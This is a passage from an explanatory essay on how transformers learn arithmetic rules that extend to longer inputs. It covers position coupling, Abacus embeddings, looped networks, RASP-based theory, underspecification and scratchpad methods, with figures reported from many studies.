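The units digits 3, 9 and 2 share position number 8, the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 share 7, and the hundreds digits 6, 0 and 7 share 6. The network can find the digits it needs by matching position numbers instead of counting tokens, however long the sum is. During training, the numbering starts at a random point, so every position vector is trained even though the sums are short.

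After training on sums of up to 30 digits, the median network got more than 95 percent of 200-digit sums right. In the same comparison, networks with index hints worked on sums of at most 50 digits and failed completely from 70 digits on. Networks also did poorly when ordinary position numbers started at a random point and were not shared between digits. Training all the position vectors is therefore not enough if they don't show which digits belong together.

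The reach of these networks depends on how long the training sums are:

| Longest sums in training | Reach in Zhou and colleagues (best run) | Reach in Cho and colleagues (median run) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 200 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 200 digits |

The comparison favours Zhou and colleagues because it compares their best runs with median runs. The second column stops at 200 digits only because Cho and colleagues provided no position numbers for longer sums. In a separate experiment, training on sums of up to 160 digits gave strong results on sums of up to 500 digits.

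Cho and colleagues examined the attention heads in a network with one layer and two heads. One head attended to the two digits in the current column, while the other attended to the two digits and the answer digit in the column just completed. Those three tokens are enough to determine the carry. For example, if the tens digits are 5 and 4, they sum to 9, so the column produces a carry only if it received one from the units. If its answer digit is 0, the column must have totalled 10, and a carry of 1 goes to the hundreds.

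Whenever a column's digits sum to 9, the answer digit determines the carry in this way, so the test is exact, unlike the shortcuts that use only a few neighbouring columns. The attention patterns suggest that the network uses this test, but they show only which digits it attends to, not what it computes from them.

Cho and colleagues also proved that a one-layer, two-head transformer with coupled positions can add numbers of up to 2^⌊(*d* − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where *d* is the length of its vectors. A *d* of only 37 is enough for 1,022 digits. A one-layer transformer with no position information can't tell 12 + 34 from 21 + 43, because both contain the same tokens. They calculated that such a network could get at most 6.2 percent of three-digit sums right.

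### Abacus embeddings and the limits of a numbering scheme

McLeish and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method and called it Abacus embeddings. They reversed the operands as well as the answer and labeled each digit by its position within its own number, so the units digit always came first. They trained each network for one day on one graphics processor, using numbers of up to 20 digits. The networks got up to 99 percent of 100-digit sums right and at least 95 percent of 120-digit sums. Their results also varied much less between runs than those of Zhou and colleagues.

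The 120-digit limit comes from how digit positions were numbered in training. The starting point in that experiment was a random number from 1 to 101, so the last digit of a 20-digit number could have a position number of at most 120. When McLeish and colleagues changed the range of starting points, the length of the numbers the networks could add also changed. Like the eight-digit calculator's limit, this one isn't evidence against the method.

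McLeish and colleagues also trained networks to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. In this task, Abacus embeddings, which number the digits within each number, helped with longer numbers but not with longer lists. On numbers of up to 30 digits, networks with Abacus embeddings sorted 69 percent of lists correctly, compared with 55 percent for FIRE. On lists of up to 30 numbers, they sorted 10 percent correctly, compared with 21 percent for FIRE. In multiplication, networks with Abacus embeddings were almost perfect up to the 15 digits they trained on but did not extend well beyond that.

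A sum with many operands also needs more than one set of position numbers, since the network has to identify which numbers to add next. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025) added a second position number to each token and trained the network to write running totals. For 57 + 48 + 96, it writes 000, 057, 105 and 201, with the digits of each total reversed. Each running total shares its second position number with the operand to be added to it, so 000 is paired with 57, 057 with 48, and 105 with 96.

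The median network trained to add up to ten numbers of up to 10 digits each got at least 90 percent of sums right when adding up to thirty 30-digit numbers. Networks that wrote the same running totals but didn't use coupled positions failed completely at adding thirteen 13-digit numbers. The method also worked for multiplication when each token had three position numbers. Networks trained on 10-digit operands multiplied 20-digit numbers by 15-digit numbers with at least 78.55 percent accuracy.

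### Repeating the same layers

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't take more steps within a forward pass when a sum is longer. A looped transformer can, because it applies the same block of layers repeatedly. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) used one loop for each digit of a binary sum.

Binary addition suits this design because a procedure can work on every column at once. Each loop adds the columns without carrying, then moves any carries one place to the left for the next loop to add. For 11 + 01, which is 3 + 1 in decimal, the first loop gives 10 and a carry of 10. The second loop adds these to give 00 and a carry of 100, and the third gives 100, which is 4 in decimal.

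Fan and colleagues gave the network only the question, the final answer and the number of loops, without showing it these steps. Since a five-digit sum had to be right after five loops and a six-digit sum after six, the same block had to work for different numbers of repetitions. After training on sums of fewer than 20 digits, the network was still almost perfect on sums 10 digits beyond its training limit, where ordinary transformers failed. It did not need reversed digits or positional encoding. For addition, stopping at the loop where the network's predictions had the highest confidence worked almost as well as giving it the correct number of loops.

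McLeish and colleagues found that looping helps even when the digits are aligned. They raised accuracy on sums longer than those in training from 92.9 to 99.1 percent by running eight layers twice and feeding the original input back in at each layer.

Internal evidence from another task supports the idea that a looped network repeats one procedure on longer inputs, though success on those inputs doesn't prove it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studied looped transformers that follow chains of relations through a knowledge graph, a set of facts that link one thing to another. Training covered inputs of up to length 12. The study traced a circuit that selects the next relation and moves to the next item, and found that it still worked past that length. When the researchers replaced an internal cue at step 14 of a longer input, the network chose the right next item only 9.4 percent of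 the time.

### Learning from a longer related task

A network can also learn to add longer numbers without a special encoding if it is trained on a related task with longer numbers. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with ordinary rotary encoding on reversed sums of up to 16 digits. Networks trained only on addition failed on longer sums, but some that were also trained on subtraction with up to 32 digits could add 32-digit numbers.

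Another pair of tasks had the same effect. In one, the network adds each column and ignores carries. In the other, it marks where the carries arrive. For 478 + 356, the answers are 724 and 110, and adding them digit by digit gives the right sum, 834. The longer training examples therefore contained both parts of a 32-digit sum, and only their combination was new. The transfer from subtraction is more impressive, since borrowing differs from carrying.

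Addition did not improve when the longer task was to copy the first operand, so seeing longer inputs was not enough by itself. Transfer also tended to succeed when the model used the same attention heads for both tasks. But the results varied between runs with different starting weights, and accuracy on 17- to 32-digit sums fluctuated during training. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, which neither task had covered.

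Cai and colleagues also found that training on ordinary text first helps. They fine-tuned saved versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, on short sums. Versions that had trained on more text could then add longer numbers, even though the model could hardly do the task before fine-tuning.

### Learning each step on a grid

The longest extensions come from networks that learn individual steps of a procedure. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a small network that reads one square of a grid, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring square. They wrote a program that adds in this way and trained the network on records of what the program read, what it wrote and where it moved. The network didn't see the program's internal state, such as whether it was carrying a digit.

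The researchers used only 225 examples for decimal addition: all 100 pairs of single digits, 100 pairs of three-digit numbers that repeat one digit, such as 777 + 444, and 25 others. They found no errors in their best network at up to 2,450 digits, the length at which the processor ran out of memory. A network for binary addition learned from 20 examples and made no errors at up to 3,850 digits. Multiplication extended from 5 digits to 600 in binary and 180 in decimal.

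The tests at each length used only ten random pairs, but they also included every pair of numbers that repeat a single digit, because of failures found in an earlier network, the Neural GPU. That network learned from questions and answers alone. After training on binary numbers of up to 20 digits, it could add and multiply random numbers of 2,000 digits, though only in a few training runs, which differed in their random starting values. Price and colleagues later found that every trained version failed on some highly regular examples with only a few digits, which random tests had missed.

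Wei (2026) went further in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, using a network of only 321 weights. In this design, called a neural cellular automaton, the same small network updates every cell of a grid based on the three-by-three block around it. To multiply two binary numbers, Wei first fills the grid with the products of each digit of one number with each digit of the other. These products then move diagonally into a single column with one row for each place value.

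For binary 11 × 11, which is 3 × 3 in decimal, all four digit products are 1. They give one unit, two twos and one four. The two twos make another four, and the two fours make an eight, so the answer is 1001, which is 9. Every step involves only neighbouring cells.

Wei trained the network on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits. It then multiplied numbers correctly at every length tested, up to 4,096 binary digits, or about 1,230 decimal digits. In training, it received random intermediate states of the grid and had to predict the correct next state. It also rounded every cell to a whole number after each step so small errors could not build up.

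Transformers trained on the same grid predicted single steps perfectly but failed when repeating those steps on larger grids. Wei attributes this to softmax, which spreads attention differently when there are more cells. So a network that predicts every step correctly in training may not have learned a step it can reuse.

### How much of the rule does the designer supply?

Each of these changes gives the network part of the solution:

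| Change | What the designer supplies | What the network still has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed digits | The order of the columns | Matching the digits, adding and carrying |
| Index hints | A label for each column | Using the labels, adding and carrying |
| Position coupling and Abacus | The match between digits | Adding and carrying |
| Looped transformer | Repetition of one block, and the number of loops in training | What to do in each loop |
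| Related tasks | Longer examples of similar or partial calculations | Applying them to addition |
| Agent on a grid | Every visible step of a correct procedure | The internal state that connects the steps |
| Multiplication grid | All the digit products, and the correct next state | How to update one cell |

With position coupling, a program outside the network works out which digits belong together in every sum, so the method's successes don't show that a transformer can discover this from short sums. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their method as a way to "instill the *known* structure of the task". Still, once the network is given the matching digits, training on 30-digit sums usually produces a procedure for adding and carrying that also works on 200-digit sums.

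Wei's result shows that training can find an exact local rule and that a network can apply it thousands of times without error. But the grid already contains every digit product, and the training data include the correct result of each step, so the network is given most of the multiplication algorithm before it learns anything.

At the extreme, the designer can set all the weights by hand. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public challenge to build the smallest transformer that adds 10-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. The challenge ranks hand-coded networks separately from trained ones, because a hand-coded network shows only that the architecture can represent addition. The trained networks must be trained with a general learning algorithm, but entrants can design the data format and the architecture, so they can still build a good deal of knowledge about addition into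 a trained network.

A natural reply is that people need this kind of help too. Teachers show children how to line up the columns in a place-value notation that took centuries to develop, rather than leaving them to discover addition from a list of sums and answers. McLeish and colleagues point out that people align the digits before they add, and Wei compares the grid with long multiplication as taught in school. Papazov and colleagues argue that real learners watch the intermediate steps as well as the result. Most people couldn't add two 30-digit numbers written on one line without rewriting them, but we wouldn't conclude that they don't know how to add.

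This is a good answer to the charge that a helpful format is cheating, but the two cases still aren't equal. A person who knows column addition can copy a sum of any length from one line into columns. In these experiments, a program does the copying, so the network never has to recognize that the sum needs rearranging. Someone also has to know the structure of the task in advance. Fan and colleagues note that special formats depend on the problem and may not exist for others.

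In the SmolLM experiment, some of what helped the model add longer numbers came from ordinary text rather than a format designed for addition. Even a well-chosen format doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the rule. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, every run had the same hints, encoding and training sums, but only some of the networks learned a procedure that extended to 100 digits.

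## What decides which of the rules that fit the data a model learns?

Two networks with the same architecture, data format and training sums can still learn different procedures, as the runs with index hints showed. Whether a network learns a particular rule depends on whether a transformer can represent it, whether training finds it, and whether training is more likely to produce it than other rules that fit the examples equally well.

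One of these conditions can be met without another. The small Qwen2.5 model's weights could hold a procedure for adding 30-digit numbers, but training never produced one. The networks that ignored every digit beyond the fifth found a rule that fit all their data, but that rule wasn't addition.

### A programming language for transformers

In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language built from operations that a transformer's layers can carry out. A program takes a sequence and returns one of the same length. Some operations change each item separately, as an MLP does. Others select the positions that meet a condition and average the values there, as attention does. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

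RASP can express programs that a transformer could run but would be unlikely to learn. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), which introduced index hints, therefore defines a restricted version called RASP-L. Its values must be small whole numbers. A program can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving them. Position vectors that let a network halve positions up to 20 may not work at position 50.

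Counting has a short RASP-L program. Given 2 and 5, the model must write 2, 3, 4, 5. At each step the program compares the latest number with the end number, stops if they are equal, and otherwise adds one. The same program works for counts of any length. A network trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was nearly perfect on counts of 100, but networks trained on counts of a single length did not generalize to longer counts at all.

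Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must describe the solution, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs. They reasoned that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data.

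Their experiments agreed with the conjecture. Networks could count, sort, find the most common item in a list, and copy lists without repeated items, even on inputs longer than those in training. These tasks all have short programs. The networks failed on longer inputs for addition, copying lists with repeats, and parity (deciding whether a row of bits contains an even number of 1s). For addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs just five tokens longer than those in training.

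The RASP-L conjecture is about behaviour, so a network that generalizes to longer inputs need not contain anything like the RASP-L program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn. It argues that a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations chaotically until one of them starts to improve its score, and that the right one may never do so.

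### Forward and reversed addition

Ordinary addition is hard to write in RASP-L because matching the digits requires arithmetic on their positions. Index hints remove the need for that arithmetic, and a short program is enough if the answer is also reversed. If the answer stays in the normal order, the program with hints is much longer because it has to work out each carry from all the remaining columns at once.

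Zhou and colleagues trained networks to write the answer either forwards or in reverse, and tested them on random sums and on harder sums in which a carry runs through the whole number, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. With hints, networks using either order could solve random sums longer than those in training. On hard 50-digit sums, most networks that wrote the answer in reverse were perfect once their training sums went beyond 40 digits, but those that wrote it forwards failed completely. A shortcut that looks at only a few columns would explain the forwards networks' results, since it gets nearly all random sums right but misses long carries.

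The researchers then chose the training sums so that carry chains of every length were equally common. Networks that wrote the answer forwards could now extend addition even to the hard sums. Ruling out the shortcut with new examples was enough to change what the networks learned.

In another experiment, two rules fit all the training data. The network read 20 bits and had to answer 1 only if all of them were 1s. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so checking all 20 bits and checking only the first 15 gave the same answers. Zhou and colleagues then tested the network on inputs with a 0 among the last five bits, and it got every one right. Checking all 20 bits takes one line of RASP-L, and checking only the first 15 would take a longer program.

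The networks that ignored digits beyond the fifth did the opposite, although in both cases part of the input had never varied in training. A likely reason is that searching for a 0 requires no information about position, whereas adding does. If so, whether a network extends a rule to the part of its input that never varied depends on which rule is simpler for that kind of network, which may not be the rule a person would consider simpler.

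### A guarantee for an idealized learner

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is difficult to prove that a task lies outside it. Andy Yang and David Chiang's C-RASP (2024) is a more precise language based on counting. At each position, a program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, and it can add, subtract and compare these counts. For example, a single program can test whether brackets balance in a string of any length by checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the two counts are equal at the end.

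In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues extended C-RASP so that programs could also refer to nearby tokens and to positions that repeat at regular intervals. They proved that if a task has such a program, an idealized learner given the right answer to every input of up to *n*/2 tokens will be right on every input of up to *n* tokens, once *n* is large enough. For each *n*, the learner picks almost the simplest transformer that fits all the answers it was given, where simpler means fewer layers and heads, lower precision, smaller weights and less position-based attention between distant tokens.

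The proof works because only finitely many algorithms fall below a given level of complexity. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, and the learner then discards it, so eventually only algorithms that are always right remain.

Real training instead uses a sample of the possible inputs and adjusts the weights step by step, with no assurance of reaching the simplest solution. The theorem also leaves open how large *n* has to be, and it covers only networks with absolute positional encodings or none.

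The guarantee doesn't cover adding *n*-digit numbers. To show this, Huang and colleagues imagined splitting the input between two people. For any task the guarantee covers, the first person can tell the second everything that matters in a message, such as a few counts, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. But if each person holds one of two numbers to be added, the second can't write down the sum without learning every digit of the first person's number, which takes about 3,300 bits for a 1,000-digit number. The idealized learner would therefore need increasingly complex networks as the numbers got longer.

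This is consistent with the success of position coupling, which shows the network which digits match through an encoding that the theorem doesn't cover. Index hints raise a different problem, because longer numbers need more labels. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes both an extended language, C\*-RASP, and guarantees for learners whose vocabulary can grow with the input.

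Huang and colleagues also tested the theory on 17 sets of strings that simple machines can recognize. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of them and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 tokens handled strings of 150 tokens for the 13 sets with programs and failed on the other four. The researchers had tried different training settings until one did well at lengths up to 100, so the successes show only that some settings lead to a general solution.

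### How long do the training examples have to be?

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first estimates for transformers with one or two layers. They argue that a short input can stand in for a long one. For example, if a network's output depends only on the proportion of 1s, it gives the same output for a 10,000-token string with 30 percent 1s as for a ten-token string with three 1s. Two networks that agree on all short strings must therefore also agree on the long ones, provided that every long string has a short one that can stand in for it in both networks.

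The training length that guarantees this grows with the size of the weights, the accuracy required, the vocabulary size (the number of different tokens), and the interval at which the positional pattern repeats. One part of the bound for one-layer networks grows with the sixth power of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary multiplies that part by 64. These lengths are sufficient but may be far longer than a network needs. In Izzo and colleagues' experiments, the error on longer inputs levelled off, and training on longer examples lowered that level.

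*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) found computable bounds for a restricted class of two-layer C-RASP programs. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, then proved that no computable bound exists for two-layer programs in general. They showed how to write, for any equation in whole numbers, a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if its letter counts encode a solution, so the program rejects every string if the equation has no solution.

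We can't calculate a length by which any two programs of a given size must disagree if they ever do. If we could, we would run the equation's program on every string up to that length, and if it rejected them all, we would know that the equation had no solution. But mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution for every equation. A learner can't calculate such a length either, even if it sees every possible example up to whatever length it chooses.

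A bound does exist if the transformer rounds its numbers to a fixed precision throughout, but it grows exponentially with the size of the network. For example, the threshold in the rule "accept any string with at least 1,048,576 *a*'s" takes only 21 bits to write down, yet the rule agrees with "reject everything" on every string shorter than that threshold. No ordinary test would distinguish the two rules, just as none would distinguish quus from addition. These are worst cases, however, and Yang and colleagues don't show that training tends to find such rules.

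### When a few long examples beat many short ones

With a fixed amount of training text, a developer has to choose between more examples and longer ones. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies this choice for fixed-precision transformers without positional encoding. As such a network reads a string, it passes through stages that it can't return to. For instance, once it has read an *a*, it can't go back to never having read one. Training strings too short to reach the last stage contain no information about what happens there.

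If the learned network fits *N* random training strings of up to *K* tokens, its error on longer strings is at most about

*B* / (*N* × *a*(*K*)),

where *B* depends on the sizes of the networks and *a*(*K*) is a lower limit on the chance that a string of length *K* reaches a final stage. Doubling *N* only halves the bound. Increasing *K* can shrink it much faster when *a*(*K*) is still tiny.

One of their tasks was to detect whether a string contained every symbol in an alphabet. With 15 symbols, a million random strings of length 15 would include about three that contain them all. Half a million random strings of length 30, which have the same total number of tokens, would include about 44,000, or about 9 percent.

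Henry and colleagues trained transformers on this task and two others and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. Longer training strings greatly reduced the number of examples the networks needed. More complex tasks required more and longer examples, but the size of the trained network made little difference. The constants in the bound are too large for it to give realistic numbers for a particular model.

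Length helps here because longer strings are more likely to contain the informative events. It would help much less with carries in addition. In a random sum, the chance that ten columns in a row, starting at a given column, each sum to 9 is one in ten billion, so even a 100-digit sum has only about a one in 100 million chance of containing such a run. Zhou and colleagues obtained such cases directly by choosing sums with long carry chains.

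### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with what transformers do. They worked out whether each theory classes each of 19 tasks as easy or hard, proving new results where the literature had gaps. The tasks included majority (whether most bits are 1s), parity, bracket matching, looking up items in a list, and binary addition.

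They then ran three experiments. In the first, they trained small transformers on up to 65,536 examples of each task and tested them on new questions of the same size. In the second, they trained networks on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256, with five runs for each of 27 combinations of network size and positional encoding. In the third, they tested five pretrained language models without reasoning. They counted a task as easy if at least one model reached 90 percent, adjusted for guessing on most tasks.

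The table shows how often each theory was right. The last row, for comparison, shows the score for calling every task hard.

| Theory | What it focuses on | Same size | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Counting | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | Attention to one token at a time, with no counting | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | Shallow circuits of simple logic gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
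| BAPO | Information passed from earlier to later text | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | Shallow circuits that can also count | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| MPC | Messages between many small computers | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | How often changing one bit changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| *Every task is hard* | | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP did best among the theories that cover every task, and it was the only one to beat the blanket guess on longer inputs. None of the theories beat the blanket guess for pretrained models, which solved only two of the 17 tasks without reasoning. Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of failure were generally more reliable than predictions of success. A theory can show that some setting of the weights solves a task, but training may never reach that setting.

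A theory can also make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. Four of the seven theories correctly predict that parity is hard, three of them because their model of a transformer cannot express it. But the networks could not even fit their training data, getting between 49.7 and 59.1 percent of the training examples right with eight-bit inputs and 65,536 examples. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, few enough for a network to memorize, so the obstacle must have been in training. Sensitivity is the only one of the seven theories that is about learning, and it explains the failure by how precisely the weights would have to be set.

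Binary addition was hard in all three experiments, as C-RASP, Star-free and BAPO predicted. But accuracy on larger sums improved with more data and varied widely between runs, which again suggests that the rule is hard to find through training.

C-RASP's main failure was on a task where the network finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. Plain C-RASP can't express this task because it counts over all earlier positions and can't look up a particular one, but some networks learned it and generalized to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues used a version of C-RASP that includes nearby tokens and can express some forms of the task, so the failure counts mainly against the plain version.

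Even when C-RASP correctly classes a task as "easy", training can rarely produce a model that extends it. C-RASP's prediction that transformers could match brackets nested to any depth counts as a success, but only one run out of 135 extended this task to size 256.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification when several different rules fit the training data equally well. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google drew attention to it in 2020 with examples from image recognition, medicine and language. They trained sets of models that differed only in details such as the random starting weights. The models did about equally well on held-out data like their training data, but their performance differed much more under new conditions. For example, models trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina varied most on pictures from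 a type of camera that was not in the training data.

Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen found an even larger difference in 2019. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and were trained on the same examples, but the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer varied. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

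The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model could conclude that it does if it assumes a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the other one. This heuristic works on most of the training examples. Accuracy on the swapped sentences ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent, and the ordinary test score gave almost no indication of which copies would fail.

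BERT is very old by the field's standards, and we can learn little about current models from its exact scores. But runs on addition vary in the same way.

### What researchers can predict before testing

For some simple tasks, researchers can predict success on longer inputs without training a network. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, studied a single attention head that uses only position. They fit its scores so that it attended to the right token at the training length, applied the same scores to a longer input, and counted how many of the new positions still attended to the right token. With rotary encoding, all of them did when the target was always the previous token. None did when the head had to copy a list, because the distance to the target grows with the list.

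Across 2,625 measurements of trained models, this calculation separated the combinations of task and encoding that extended from those that didn't, but it predicted no better than the rough rule that relative encodings extend fixed distances. Han and colleagues also exclude addition, because the right answer depends on which tokens appear as well as their positions.

Researchers can therefore use the theory to predict that a model is likely to fail at a task in a given format, and to choose a better format or more informative examples, as Zhou and colleagues did to extend addition to longer numbers. They can't yet use it to tell how far a particular network will extend a task, or which of several runs with equal training scores has learned the rule. Even if the conjecture is right, they often can't work out what it predicts, because finding the shortest RASP-L program that fits a set of examples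 is probably infeasible in general.

A model's behavior is much easier to predict once someone has a specific alternative to the rule in mind. Xu and colleagues could predict a network's scores on longer sums once they knew which digits it ignored. McCoy and colleagues could separate the 100 copies of BERT with swapped sentences because they already suspected the word-overlap heuristic. An alternative that nobody has thought of can go unnoticed, since it may give the same answers as the rule on all the usual test examples.

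## Do written steps, supplied rules and tools make a model follow the rule?

When a network outputs only an answer, researchers have to guess which alternatives to the rule it might be using. If it also writes out its steps, they can compare each one with the rule. Written steps also make the task easier, because the network no longer has to do all the carrying internally.

### One column at a time

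Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained language models to write intermediate steps, which they called a scratchpad, before the answer. For 29 + 57, the model wrote lines with the following contents:

| Digits left to add | Answer so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| 29 + 57 | | 0 |
| 2 + 5 | 6 | 1 |
| | 86 | 0 |

To get from the first line to the second, the model needs only the 9, the 7 and the carry of 0, which is one of the 200 cases in the addition table. It then writes the result as text, which later forward passes can read. Since each line leaves out the digits already added, the next pair is always at the right-hand end of the two numbers. A longer sum also gets more forward passes, whereas a model that answers directly has to produce the first digit in a single pass.

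Writing a result down also removes small errors. An internal value close to 1 becomes the token 1, so the next step starts from an exact value.

Nye and colleagues trained models with 2 million to 1 billion weights to add numbers of up to 8 digits, then tested them on numbers of 9 and 10 digits. Without a scratchpad, where a model writes out its intermediate steps, even the largest model failed completely on the longer sums. With one, accuracy on these sums improved steadily with model size. Scratchpads also helped on other tasks, such as predicting the output of simple computer programs. A much larger model was right for 41.5 percent of the programs when it traced them line by line, and 20 percent when it answered directly.

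However, one or two extra digits is a short extension, and the scratchpad adds a new difficulty because every line repeats the remaining digits, so the model must copy longer numbers than it copied in training. Small transformers often fail to copy lists longer than those they trained on when the lists contain repeated items, as long numbers do.

### Right answers from wrong working

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication, with and without written steps. Either way, the model was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones. In two runs that cost about $90,000, they kept training far past the point where accuracy levelled off, to see whether the model would eventually generalize, an effect known as grokking. It still did no better on larger problems.

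Dziri and colleagues then checked the working line by line. Models usually got single steps right but rarely combined many of them without a mistake. Some lines contained a correct result that did not follow from the lines before it. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it had not trained on, 82.3 percent of its correct answers came with at least one error in the working. The researchers suggest that the model may have seen many of these multiplication problems with their answers in its original training text, which would contain far fewer worked solutions.

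They also found that models did better on problems whose partial calculations had appeared more often in training, and concluded that models match familiar pieces instead of applying a general method. The mismatch between working and answers is better evidence for this than the frequencies, because a learner acquiring the general method would also be more reliable on steps it had practised more.

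Accuracy also depends on how much work each written step requires. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) first trained small models to divide by guessing large parts of the answer, which worked on about 4 percent of problems. Accuracy reached 86.7 percent when the models used school long division, which finds one digit at a time, and were trained in stages. Multiplication stayed poor because the last step of the scratchpad required adding as many as nine numbers at once. Even with the better scratchpad, the model solved no problems with four-digit numbers, a length missing from its training.

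### Taking the steps away

A network can also learn from written steps and then answer without them. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. One network, trained only on questions and answers, got about 1 percent of products right, although about 81 percent of its individual digits were correct. A 12-layer network did no better.

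Another network began training with the full working. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the working, until only the question and the answer were left. Yuntian Deng and colleagues developed this method, called implicit chain of thought. After training, the network multiplied four-digit numbers with 100 percent accuracy on the test set without writing any steps.

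To see what it had to learn, number the digits of *a* and *b* from the right, starting at 0. The total for column *k* is

*t*ₖ = (the sum of all products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + the carry from column *k* − 1.

The answer digit is the remainder when *t*ₖ is divided by 10, and the carry is the number of whole tens. For 12 × 34, the totals are 2 × 4 = 8, then 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, then 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, where the added 1 is the carry, which gives 408. In a four-digit product, the middle columns combine the most digit pairs and larger carries. The network trained only on answers learned the digits near both ends but not the four in the middle.

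In the successful network, each first-layer attention head attended to a pair of digits, and the network stored information about their product at that position in the text. Second-layer heads then retrieved the products needed for the current column. Bai and colleagues could also read the column total from this network's internal state much more accurately than from the failed network's.

They tested this explanation by training a network without written steps but with an extra penalty for errors in its internal column totals. It reached 99 percent accuracy. The penalty specifies which intermediate quantity to compute, so the designers again supplied part of the method.

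A smaller change can also help, although the paper's title suggests a general limit of transformers. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, put spaces between the digits. Three networks trained this way, without written working, got 78, 80 and 89 percent of four-digit products right, while one trained without spaces got 1 percent. These networks had six layers and a million training examples, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Bai and colleagues. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that each space gives the network a position used only to predict the next digit.

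At these positions, the network represented the incoming carry, which can be as large as 30 in multiplication, as an angle on a circle. When the researchers replaced the internal state at one middle column's position with the state from a problem with a different carry, the answer digit changed to match the new carry in up to 84 percent of cases. This mechanism is more specific than a collection of range heuristics, though it covers only four-digit numbers. Wei argues that the need to connect distant digits is a "mirage" created by writing the problem on one line, since each step on a multiplication grid involves only neighbouring cells. The effect of spaces supports the broader point that some of the difficulty comes from the format.

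A network may also follow a procedure less reliably after it learns to work without writing out the steps. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks such as adding 15 to 25 small numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by 7. Networks that wrote every running total usually did well on ordinary lists and on lists chosen to have unusual totals. When the researchers gradually removed the written steps, many networks still did well on ordinary lists, but far fewer did well on the unusual ones. In the runs the researchers tracked, accuracy on unusual lists fell as they removed more steps.

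Some single-layer networks succeeded on ordinary lists, so they can't have been carrying out the steps one after another in successive layers. They had found a shortcut that does many steps at once. Removing the written steps had therefore replaced a more general procedure with a heuristic, and the score on ordinary lists didn't show this change.

### Putting the rule in the prompt

A simpler approach is to tell the language model the rule. Barman and colleagues gave models a complete procedure for addition and asked them to record every step before giving the sum. Each line of the record lists what remains of each number, the carry and the answer so far. For 95 + 17, the first line has 95, 17, a carry of 0 and an empty answer. The next has 9, 1, a carry of 1 and the answer "2". The last has no digits left, a carry of 1 and the answer "12", so the sum is 112.

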